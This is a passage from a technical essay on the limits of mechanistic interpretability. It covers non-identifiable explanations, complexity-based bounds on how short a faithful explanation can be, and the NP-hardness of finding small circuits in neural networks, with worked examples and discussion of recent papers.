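The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, an early language model. When the probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative, they beat random guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer. When they predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the results from the middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random copies. A third experiment used activations in Pythia-160m to predict the coordinates of places. The word embeddings, which enter the network before its first layer, gave an R² of about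 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 by the last of the randomised layers, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones.

Much of the information about sentiment is in the words themselves, and random layers pass it on. A fair measure of what training added to BERT is therefore the improvement over the random copies. This is much smaller than the improvement over guessing, but the results do not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

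But random baselines can't resolve non-identifiability. A trained network with two real mechanisms for the same behaviour would pass the test, and a researcher could still report either one. The paper recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest average error on those questions. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

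### Ruling out rivals

Asking more questions about a network can break a tie between explanations, but preferring smaller circuits may not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an OR gate in which two nodes, A and B, each copy an input X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the gate's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out only {A, B}. No rule based on size can separate {A} from {B}, because the two nodes are interchangeable.

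Now suppose the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0. The real system outputs 1, but the circuit {B} does not include A, so it predicts 0 and fails. Forcing B to 1 eliminates {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. Adding questions can never increase the number of candidates that answer all of them correctly.

This worked because the researcher knew where to intervene. In a large network, backups may operate only on some inputs, and finding the interventions that reveal them is an open problem. The 159 assignments in the XOR network had already passed every interchange intervention for their formulas, so more interventions of that kind would not have distinguished between them.

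A researcher can also rule out some answers by making explicit assumptions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state the conditions under which each causal claim follows from the evidence. For activation patching, these conditions include that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that patching does not activate a normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu found no section dedicated to such assumptions in any of ten prominent papers. A larger check of 30 papers gave the same result, but it used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about the full texts.

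Assumptions can be useful even if they leave some ambiguity. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) studies hidden variables that researchers know only through their effects. In general, researchers can recover these variables only up to an arbitrary relabelling of their values. Under simple extra conditions, the ambiguity can shrink to a change of scale and zero point, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

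Some explanations that seem to compete may be compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one circuit can have several interpretations, each at a different level of abstraction, and argues that this ambiguity must be accepted in order to compare interpretations meaningfully. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise suggest that their visibly different copying circuits belong to one class of interchangeable circuits, and they found the same pattern in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement. Their tests would have missed very small differences in function, or differences inside a component.

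### Using an explanation that is not unique

Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network only needs to support prediction or control, which it can do without being unique.

This works when all the rival explanations give the same answer to the question at hand. In the OR example, someone who knows only the circuit {A} can predict the output for every ordinary input. But disabling A will not remove the behaviour, so the same explanation would mislead someone trying to control the network.

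One practical response is to repeat the search and combine the results, but it matters how they are combined. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select, which filters out accidental choices. With a pair of backups, A and B, this rule can discard half of the mechanism or more. If a third of the runs select A, a third select B and the rest miss both because of noise, neither reaches a majority, so the rule discards both. Keeping every edge that any run selects would preserve both, but the circuit would be larger and have more accidental edges to check.

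## Must a faithful explanation be as long as the model?

Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for one small network. A researcher can also face the opposite problem, where a network's behaviour is too complicated for any short explanation to capture. A complete and exact explanation always exists, because the weights and the code that runs them determine every output, but it is too long for anyone to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that a person reading day and night at a normal speed would read about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per weight, or seven years of reading. Two recent theorems address when a shorter explanation could replace the full one.

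### Counting explanations

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on every input. The choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator attached.

Most functions have no short program because there are too few short programs. There are 2^m − 1 strings of fewer than m bits, and each can describe at most one function exactly. A function that takes three bits and returns one has 8 possible inputs, so a table of its outputs takes 8 bits, and there are 2^8 = 256 such functions. Only 255 strings are shorter than 8 bits, so at least one function has no description shorter than its table. Only 31 strings are shorter than 5 bits, so at most 31 of the 256 functions, or about 12%, have a description that short.

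The shortage gets worse as functions get larger. With ten input bits, the table has 1,024 entries, and fewer than one function in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than its table.

This counting argument applies to functions picked at random, and a useful function can be very unusual. The hidden parity on 100 bits has a table with about 10^30 entries, but we can specify which ten input bits it uses in only about 44 bits, plus a fixed amount to explain what a parity is. We cannot tell by counting whether a trained network is more like the parity or a random table.

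Allowing some errors shortens the description. Suppose an explanation of a function with ten input bits may be wrong on up to 10% of inputs. Each explanation then covers every function that differs from it on at most 102 inputs. There are at most 2^479 such functions, so most functions still need about 545 bits, roughly half the length of the function's 1,024-bit truth table.

### The Complexity Gap theorem

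*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function g that predicts the output of the model f on every input. Its Complexity Gap theorem states that if K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. This is because if g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

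The theorem concerns the complexity of the function, not the size of the file that stores the weights, so a billion-weight network that computes a parity still has a short exact explanation. It also guarantees only that an explanation simpler than the function is wrong on at least one input. For example, a network might take 1,000 bits and output "no" unless they match a randomly chosen password. Describing this network exactly takes about 1,000 bits, since the description must contain the password. The explanation "it always outputs no" is much shorter and is wrong on one input out of 2^1000. That error is negligible for most purposes, but it would matter to a safety auditor looking for a hidden trigger.

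Rao also derives a trilemma in which regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. Rao assumes that the error stops being negligible as the gap between the model's complexity and human limits grows. But the bound on the error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which does not depend on the gap. In the password example, a longer password widens the gap but makes the short explanation wrong on an even smaller share of inputs. The trilemma therefore holds if "negligible error" means no serious error on any input, but does not follow if the term means a small average error.

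An explanation can also be shorter if it covers fewer inputs. Rao considers functions whose output cannot change faster than some fixed rate, and approximates them by dividing the input space into small cells and recording one value for each. Suppose there are ten input variables between 0 and 1, the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the allowed error is 0.1. This method then needs 16 divisions along each variable, or about a trillion cells. Within a distance of 0.1 from one chosen point, a single value is enough. The method works for every such function, but a particular function may need far fewer values.

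### The Fundamental Quadrilemma

A model might be simple enough to explain only because it performs badly, so Suzuki and Wang include performance in the trade-off. Their Fundamental Quadrilemma states that four things cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret the explanation. They prove this by assuming only that an interpretable explanation must be short, without defining interpretability.

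Let x be a prompt, y the right answer and Q(y|x) the probability the model gives to that answer. A completely faithful explanation lets a fixed program compute the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. If the explanation is ℓ bits long, then

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

The first term measures how improbable the right answer is under the model, in bits, and it is small when the model performs well. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x, and c is a constant that is the same for every model, prompt and answer.

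The proof uses the explanation to compress y. Anyone with the explanation can compute the model's probabilities and use them to encode y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, since standard codes give likelier answers shorter codewords. The explanation and the encoded answer together reproduce y from x, so their combined length cannot be much less than C(y|x). If the right answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits given x and its code takes 1,000 bits, the explanation must be at least 9,000 bits long, apart from the small terms.

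That is only about 1,300 characters. A program can always contain a single answer y and print it, so C(y|x) is at most the length of y plus a constant. For a 300-word reply, the inequality therefore never rules out a faithful explanation of about 300 words.

The bound is stricter when we apply it to many answers at once. Suppose a model has memorised a million coin flips and can report any of them correctly. Together, its answers almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, and the model's surprise is close to zero. A faithful explanation of the whole model must be about a million bits long, because it has to contain the flips.

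If the flips were fresh each time, the model could not predict them. Its prediction errors would account for the complexity, and the explanation could be as short as "it gives each outcome half the time". The theorem requires a long explanation only when the right answers are predictable but no short program predicts them. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that a short program with good performance would make the quadrilemma harmless. They think such a program for language is unlikely to exist, because text generation worked poorly before large language models. But that history covers only the programs people managed to write, and there might be a short one that nobody has found.

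### Processes with no shortcut

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram reaches a similar conclusion from computational irreducibility, the claim that for some processes, the only way to learn the state after n steps is to work through all n steps. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to n is reducible, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total directly. The standard candidates for irreducible processes are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its neighbours.

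The informal definition is hard to make precise. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that a calculation could replace the system's exact steps with nearly identical ones, which should not count as a shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a definition that accounts for this and proves that no computation can reach the nth state of an irreducible system faster than simulating it. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites earlier work suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how one represents the problem.

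Irreducibility concerns running time, while the two theorems concern length, and a system can have either property without the other. The rule of a simple two-colour automaton fits in 8 bits, so its Kolmogorov complexity is small even if nobody can predict the pattern without running it. The memorised coin flips take a million bits to describe, but looking up any one of them takes a single step. Suzuki and Wang list running time among the things their theorem does not cover.

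Wolfram's evidence about machine learning comes mostly from small systems that are easy to draw. In one experiment, he searched for an arrangement of two cellular-automaton rules whose pattern dies out after exactly 50 steps, making random changes and keeping those that did not make the result worse. Most of the solutions looked like complicated behaviour that happened to work. He concludes that we can expect "limited pockets of computational reducibility" in trained systems, but no general account of how those systems work.

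This is weak evidence that no such account exists. Looking at the pictures revealed no mechanism, but a better method of analysis might. The task also had a simple solution, placing just one copy of the second rule in the right position, but the search normally missed it. The complexity therefore came from how the search worked, not from the task. Even if a network were irreducible, it would follow only that nobody can predict its outputs faster than by running it. A researcher might still be able to work out which components produce a behaviour and what removing them would do.

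The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* argues that if Wolfram is right, more powerful networks will be harder to interpret, and that rules expecting perfect explainability are "unlikely to age well".

### From the theorems to trained networks

When a model's behaviour is incompressible, meaning that no short program reproduces it, the theorems rule out any explanation that is short, exact and complete. Because no such explanation exists, neither more data nor a better algorithm would help find one.

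Nobody knows how far this applies to language models. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Researchers can show that a network is compressible by compressing it, but if they fail to compress it further, the reason may only be that their method is weak.

Trained weights can be compressed to some extent. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, about 8,500 bits of the file record only the neurons' order, which does not affect the outputs. Removing those bits would shorten the file only slightly, since a million 16-bit weights take up 16 million bits. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file by three quarters, and Wolfram notes that networks keep working with somewhat rounded weights. But rounding changes some outputs slightly, so it gives a shorter approximate description, not necessarily a shorter exact one.

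An exact description can also be short but useless. Suppose a network learned a game only by playing against itself. If training is deterministic, the training code, the rules of the game and the random seed determine every weight. Together these may be thousands of times smaller than the network, so they describe it briefly and exactly, but a researcher can learn almost nothing from them about how the network chooses a move. A function can therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity and still be hard to understand, whereas Rao equates Kolmogorov complexity with the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function.

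*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) cites both Rao and Wolfram and makes a stronger claim. Cheng argues that a complete set of readable rules for a language model would amount to an expert system, a program built from hand-written if-then rules. Expert systems have proved much weaker than language models, so the model's valuable abilities must be the ones that rules cannot capture. But the record of expert systems shows only that hand-written rules were inadequate, not that every possible set of rules would be. A complete set of rules extracted from a language model would perform as well as the model.

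Researchers rarely need an explanation that is short, exact and complete. A circuit for the copying task describes one behaviour on one kind of prompt, so it can be much shorter than the model without contradicting the theorems. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Parts of a long explanation may also be useful on their own, just as a dictionary is useful to someone who looks up one word. If a model has memorised millions of unrelated facts, a complete explanation has to list them all, but the mechanism that retrieves them might have a short description.

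The limit on length also depends on who reads the explanation. A computer that reads a billion bytes per second can read in a few seconds what would take a person seven years. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, is looking for explanations that no human needs to read, which could be as large as the model. Such an explanation has to offer a machine something that the weights alone do not, such as a faster way to estimate how the model will behave.

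## How hard is it to find the circuit behind a behaviour?

Even when a behaviour has a small circuit, finding that circuit may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that finding small circuits is NP-hard. Many cognitive scientists had hoped that artificial networks would be easy to reverse-engineer, because researchers can observe and change every part of them. The team's 2025 paper extends the analysis to many other questions about circuits.

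### The sufficient circuit problem

The central problem in the 2025 paper is called bounded local sufficient circuit:

- **Input:** a multi-layer perceptron M, an input vector x, and a whole number u no larger than the number of neurons in M.
- **Output:** a circuit C in M with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), or the answer that no such circuit exists.

A circuit here is any subset of the neurons that includes the input and output neurons, together with all the connections among them. Neurons outside the circuit count as outputting 0. Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called its bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output neuron gives 1 if its total is positive and 0 otherwise.

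In the local version of the problem, the circuit has to agree with the full network on an input the researcher already has, while in the global version it has to agree on every possible input. Researchers can also look for different kinds of small circuit. A minimum circuit has the fewest neurons of any circuit that works. A minimal circuit stops working if any neuron or group of neurons is removed from it, but a quite different circuit may work with fewer neurons.

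### A clique inside a network

The proof is a reduction from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k points that are all linked to one another. Take a graph with four points, A, B, C and D, and four links, AB, AC, BC and CD, and let k be 3. Adolfi and colleagues turn such a graph into a network with four layers:

1. One input neuron, which receives the value 1.
2. One neuron for each point, with bias 0, which reads the input neuron with weight 1.
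3. One neuron for each link, with bias −1, which reads the neurons of its two endpoints with weight 1. It outputs 1 if both endpoints are in the circuit and 0 if either is missing.
4. One output neuron, which reads every link neuron with weight 1. Its bias is −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1), or −2 here, so it needs at least three active link neurons to output 1.

The full network has ten neurons. All four link neurons output 1, so the output neuron's total is 4 − 2 = 2, and the network outputs 1.

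If the limit u is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2, which is 8, the circuit has room for three point neurons, because the input and output neurons take up two places and the three necessary link neurons take up three more. Three links have a total of three endpoints only if they form a triangle. A circuit of eight neurons therefore exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle, and here A, B and C form one. If the graph had a link AD instead of AC, the links would form a square. Any three sides of a square touch all four corners, so the smallest circuit would have nine neurons and the answer would be no.

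A computer can build this network quickly from any graph and any k. Since the clique problem is NP-hard, finding circuits is too. The global version is NP-hard by the same construction, because the network's single input can only be 0 or 1, and when it is 0 the network and all its circuits output 0.

The example also shows the difference between a minimal circuit and a minimum one. If we delete the link neuron AC from the full network, three active link neurons remain and the output is still 1. We then can't delete anything else, because the three remaining links need all four points. This nine-neuron circuit is minimal but not minimum, since the smallest circuit has eight neurons. An algorithm that deletes one component at a time, like ACDC, would stop at nine neurons if it tested AC first.

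### What the hardness results rule out

The reduction produces four layers and weights of 0 or 1, however large the graph is, so keeping networks shallow doesn't make the problem easy. Looking only for tiny circuits doesn't seem to help enough either. A network of 10,000 neurons has about 4 × 10^61 sets of 20 neurons. An algorithm that took 2^u·n² steps would need only about 10^14 steps, because its exponential part would depend on the circuit's size u and not on the network's size n. Theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of this kind, and W[1]-hardness is evidence that it has none. Adolfi and colleagues proved the circuit problem W[1]-hard even when the depth, the largest weight, the largest bias and the size of the circuit all count as parameters together. This rules out such an algorithm if FPT ≠ W[1], which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

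The global problem is formally harder than the local one. A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on every setting of 100 on-off inputs takes about 10^30 runs by the obvious method. The class Σ₂ᵖ consists of problems of the form "is there a choice that passes every one of these tests?", where each single test is quick. The global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is in this class and is as hard as anything in it. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), Barceló and colleagues found in 2020 that it is equally hard to find the smallest set of input features that fixes a neural network's output.

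The local problem is NP-complete, so a researcher can translate it efficiently into satisfiability and use solvers refined for chip design. Most theorists expect that no such translation exists for the global problem. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains why some circuits match a model on a test set but fail on other inputs. A simpler explanation is that nobody tested those inputs, but the theorem shows why testing every input is not a general solution.

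The problem stays hard even if a researcher will accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one. To show this, Adolfi and colleagues join d + 1 copies of the clique network into one network. If a fast algorithm always came within d neurons of the minimum, it would include at most d extra neurons across the d + 1 copies. In at least one copy it would therefore find a smallest circuit, which solves the clique problem. Another proof rules out fast algorithms that come within any chosen percentage of the minimum, such as 1%.

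These proofs do not rule out a fast algorithm that always finds a sufficient circuit within twice the minimum size. For two other problems, about patching and necessary circuits, the 2025 paper rules out such a guarantee for any constant factor, so "inapproximable" covers results of different strength. The paper also argues that no fast algorithm is right on all but a few instances, but it counts instances across all possible networks, and trained networks are a tiny share of these.

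The results for the main questions are below. A coNP-complete problem is like an NP-complete one, except that its "no" answers, rather than its "yes" answers, have proofs that can be checked quickly.

| Question | For a given input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: can at most u neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
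| Clamping: can fixing at most u neurons at a set value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: can activations copied into at most u neurons from another run reproduce that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit: do some u neurons or fewer overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any u neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
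| Concept neurons: which neurons respond to one list of inputs but not to another? | Polynomial time | Open |
| Quasi-minimal circuit: which circuit works and has one known breaking point? | Polynomial time | Open |

Counting sufficient circuits is also hard, so researchers have no quick general way to tell whether small circuits are common enough for a rough search to find one.

Some of the easier questions are useful. A researcher can find concept neurons by running the inputs and recording which neurons pass a threshold. Testing robustness is manageable when the chosen set is small. For example, 20 suspected backups have about a million subsets, and a computer can test the effect of removing each one.

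### Quasi-minimal circuits

A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the model's output and includes one identified neuron, called the breaking point, whose removal makes the circuit fail. The other neurons may or may not be necessary.

A researcher can find a circuit with a binary search. The researcher lists the neurons in some order and considers a series of networks, each with one more neuron removed than the last. The full network works, and the network with every neuron removed fails. The researcher tests the network halfway along the series. If it works, the search continues in the second half, and if it fails, in the first half. The search ends at a working network that fails when the next neuron is removed. That network is the circuit, and that neuron is the breaking point. For a network with a million neurons, the search takes about 20 tests.

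The result depends heavily on the order of the list. In the triangle example, if A comes first, removing it turns off the links AB and AC and immediately changes the output, so the algorithm returns all ten neurons, with A as the breaking point. If the list begins with D and then CD, the algorithm returns the eight-neuron triangle. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients to put the neurons that seem least useful first, which may give smaller circuits but doesn't guarantee any particular size.

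The breaking point also applies only to the circuit. If the list begins with AC and then D, the algorithm returns a nine-neuron circuit with D as its breaking point. But removing D from the full network leaves the triangle intact and the output unchanged, so it would not switch the behaviour off there.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They also argue that it is unlikely to find minimal circuits because it runs in polynomial time. This second claim holds for minimal circuits below a given size, but they list the complexity of finding minimal circuits of any size as open.

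### What the theorems cover

These theorems all concern multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), with single neurons as the units. Transformers contain MLPs, so the results are relevant to searches for neuron-level circuits in language models. They are less relevant to searches over larger parts. GPT-2 small, a common test model, has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, although roughly 32,000 edges connect them.

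The theorems also require the circuit's output to equal the network's output, while practitioners usually accept a circuit that is only roughly faithful. The approximations the theorems rule out concern the circuit's size, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximation of the output to future work. Finally, the results are worst-case, so they don't show whether training ever produces such hard networks.

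### Circuits with a certificate

Ordinary circuit discovery tests faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove it for every input within a small distance of chosen inputs. They join the network and a copy of the candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs, then checks whether the two outputs stay within a tolerance δ of each other throughout that region. A similar construction checks whether the circuit stays faithful when the activations outside it vary over a continuous range, not only when they are set to zero or to their average.

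The team ran the same greedy search twice on small image classifiers, once with sampled tests and once with the verifier. The search goes through the components once and deletes each one the circuit can do without. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the sampled circuits had 12.6 neurons on average and took 0.3 seconds each to find, but only 19% of them stayed faithful throughout the region around their inputs. The certified circuits all did, but they had 15.8 neurons on average and took about ten minutes each. On three other image datasets, between 10% and 47% of the sampled circuits stayed faithful throughout the region. The certified circuits there were at most about three units larger on average and took between 3 and 50 minutes.

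A circuit certified as faithful is not necessarily small, so Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality. In their example, a network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six components that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ means XOR. The network combines all six outputs with XOR, and everything cancels except x₂.

- The first five components are quasi-minimal, because removing the first one breaks the circuit.
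- The first three are locally minimal, because removing any single one breaks it. Removing both copies of x₁ together does not.
- The second and fourth are subset-minimal, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither component is enough alone. This is what Adolfi and colleagues call minimal.
- The first component alone is cardinally minimal, which means that no working circuit is smaller.

For a network with n components, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with about log n tests. Repeated passes of one-at-a-time deletion find a locally minimal circuit with at most about n² tests. A single pass, with n tests, finds a subset-minimal circuit if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The test is not monotonic in the XOR example, where adding one copy of x₁ to a faithful circuit makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues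 proved that their certificates are monotonic if they cover both the inputs and the activations outside the circuit, the range of activations includes those the inputs produce, and activations from different inputs can be mixed freely within that range.

Monotonicity doesn't make the smallest circuit easy to find. The clique network is monotonic too, because all its connections have weights of 0 or 1. Greedy deletion can still stop at a circuit of nine neurons when the smallest has eight.

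Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to search for the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components that includes at least one member of every faithful circuit. Their algorithm collects small blocking sets and computes the smallest group of components that includes at least one member of each set. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this group, so if the group is itself a faithful circuit, it is the smallest one.

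In the triangle example, blocking sets of one or two neurons are enough to find the circuit. The input neuron, the output neuron, A, B and C each block the behaviour alone. Any two link neurons form a blocking set, and so does D together with AB, AC or BC. The smallest group that includes at least one neuron from each of these sets is the eight-neuron triangle.

The search becomes hard again when a network can produce the same output in many ways, because only large sets then block all of them, and there are far more large sets to check. Computing the smallest group is also NP-hard, although good solvers exist. Hadad and colleagues searched only for blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs the greedy circuit was the same size as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists for that network and certificate.

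This work therefore addresses the hard problem directly, but on small instances. Its certificates guarantee more than a solution to the local problem would, since each covers infinitely many inputs, but less than a solution to the global problem, since those inputs all lie close to a few known ones. The verifier and the solver now carry out the exponential-time computation. Current verifiers cannot handle the largest models, as the team acknowledges, so the certificates do not yet extend to frontier language models.

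### A search policy that transfers

Most discovery methods start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* tests whether a program can learn how to search by practising on some behaviours, then apply what it learned to others. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called a policy improves by trial and reward. A gradient method called EAP-IG first ranks the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small and keeps the top 3,000. At each step, the policy cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cuts every edge leaving one component, or stops. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls sharply if faithfulness drops below a target.

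The policy trained on twelve behaviours, four of each of three kinds: completing a sentence with the right name, continuing a date range with a later year, and filling in the next argument in a description of a Python function. It was then frozen and applied to seven new behaviours, including subject–verb agreement, acronyms and simple logic puzzles. For the pronoun task, it found a circuit of 628 edges with a faithfulness of 0.997. It did worse on one logic puzzle, with 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.826. A further 80 rounds of training on that puzzle cut the circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.920.

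Several controls suggest that the policy learned something general about pruning. Policies trained from scratch on a single new behaviour for 200 rounds returned circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as the pretrained policy's after 80 rounds. The policy also did more than copy the EAP-IG ranking. Selecting the same number of edges by EAP-IG score alone would have left out between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept, and deleting those edges reduced faithfulness for nine of ten behaviours. For the six new behaviours whose components earlier researchers had identified by hand, the circuits contained all or nearly all of those components.

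But the circuits are far from the smallest known. ACDC reached a faithfulness of 0.9 on nine of the ten behaviours in the comparison, and on those nine the policy's circuits were between 1.4 and 5.8 times as large:

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: model runs | Policy: edges | Policy: model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 211 | 11,918 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Later year | 84 | 4,383 | 464 | 2,529 |
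| Function description | 502 | 19,940 | 725 | 2,448 |
| Pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 390 | 2,422 |
| First logic puzzle | 108 | 7,682 | 290 | 2,446 |

The policy's run counts exclude about 600,000 runs for training and about 40,000 for the extra rounds on each new behaviour. ACDC therefore takes fewer runs overall for any new behaviour that needs the extra rounds. The exception in the comparison was recalling capital cities, where ACDC reached only 0.72 and the policy reached 0.89.

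*MechRL* solves an easier problem than the one Adolfi and colleagues proved hard. It looks for a fairly small circuit that is roughly faithful on twenty pairs of prompts, without guaranteeing how close that circuit is to the smallest. The first filter also makes the search easier before the policy starts. For the copying task (induction), a faithful circuit was possible only when the filter kept about 16,000 edges. *MechRL* left induction out because that was too many for the policy to search.

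## Do hardness results apply to networks produced by training?

The proof that finding small circuits is NP-hard uses networks built to encode graphs, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent on large datasets. Training may never produce a network on which the search is hard.

A hardness theorem about trained networks would need a mathematical description of what training produces, and nobody has a good one. The best available guide to whether hardness results apply to these networks is experience with other NP-complete problems that people solve in practice.

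### Training a three-neuron network

One of these problems is training itself. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold and gives one of two outputs. Given a list of network inputs and their correct outputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds get the whole list right, even though the network always has only three neurons.

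The proof is a reduction from set splitting, the problem of deciding whether some items can be divided into two parts so that no group on a given list falls entirely within one part. With items 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, we can put item 2 in one part and items 1 and 3 in the other. Blum and Rivest turn this puzzle into six training examples. The inputs for the single items, 100, 010 and 001, are negative. The empty input, 000, and the inputs for the two groups, 110 and 011, are positive.

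Suppose the network outputs "positive" only when neither hidden neuron rejects the input. Each item on its own must then be rejected by at least one of them. But a neuron that accepts 000 and rejects 100 and 010 will also reject 110, because it adds the weights of the two items. So no neuron can reject every item in a group, and the items that each neuron rejects give a valid split. Six more examples, which use three extra inputs, prevent the output neuron from combining the hidden neurons in any other way.

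When the standard training method was very slow, Blum and Rivest took their theorem as evidence that training is intrinsically difficult. Developers now routinely train networks with billions of weights. The theorem is still true, but it concerns a tiny network of fixed size that must fit every example, including examples designed to be hard to fit. Developers can use a much larger network than the task requires, and they do not need the best possible weights.

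Blum and Rivest themselves found a case in which switching to a different network avoids the hardness. Training is also NP-complete for a version of their network whose output neuron computes XOR, if inputs can take three values. But a single neuron can classify any examples that this network can, provided it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. The XOR depends only on whether the two hidden sums fall on the same side of their thresholds. Subtracting each threshold from its sum and multiplying the two results gives a number whose sign shows whether they do, and this calculation involves nothing more complicated than products of pairs of inputs. With 100 inputs, the neuron receives about 5,000 numbers, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

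Circuit discovery may be able to avoid its hardness results in a similar way, since the theorems do not rule out a fast method that finds circuits up to twice the minimum size. However, a researcher who finds a circuit of 600 edges usually cannot tell whether the smallest has 500 or 50, whereas developers can measure directly whether a trained network predicts new data well.

The success of training also depends on which tasks people choose. Gradient descent still fails on large hidden parities, and developers do not deploy networks that failed to learn.

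### Satisfiability in practice

Satisfiability was the first problem proved NP-complete, in the 1970s. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, programs that solve it improved by orders of magnitude around 2000 and are now standard tools for checking hardware and software.

Much of the improvement came from conflict-driven clause learning. The solver assigns values to variables one at a time and works out which other values each choice forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. For example, if setting both a and b to true always leads to a contradiction, the new clause is "not a or not b", which eliminates a quarter of all assignments at once.

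*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* describes an experiment that ran 20-year-old SAT solvers on new hardware and modern solvers on 20-year-old hardware, and concludes that better algorithms contributed more to the progress than faster computers did. An engineer in 1990 who could not solve a large formula might have blamed NP-completeness, but for many practical formulas the cause was inadequate tools.

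How hard a formula is to solve can depend much more on its structure than on its size. *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) notes that solvers can often handle practical problems with millions of variables, whereas the hardest random formulas challenge even the best solvers at much smaller sizes. The solvers it tested included Kissat, which had won all the main tracks of the 2024 solver competition.

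A trained network is not random either, but a circuit search may not be able to use its structure. Circuit researchers also cannot check their results as easily as solver designers can. Anyone can check whether an assignment satisfies a formula, and modern solvers produce a checkable proof when no assignment does. Competitions since 2002 have also compared solvers on shared test problems. For most networks, nobody knows the smallest correct circuit, so researchers cannot compare their results with it.

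### What circuit experiments show

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure, such as redundancy, that makes circuits easy to find. A rough search is more likely to find a small circuit if there are many of them. But they think the experiments so far count against this possibility. Researchers have reported circuits that stop matching the network on new inputs, contain unnecessary components, or vary with the task and the settings of the analysis.

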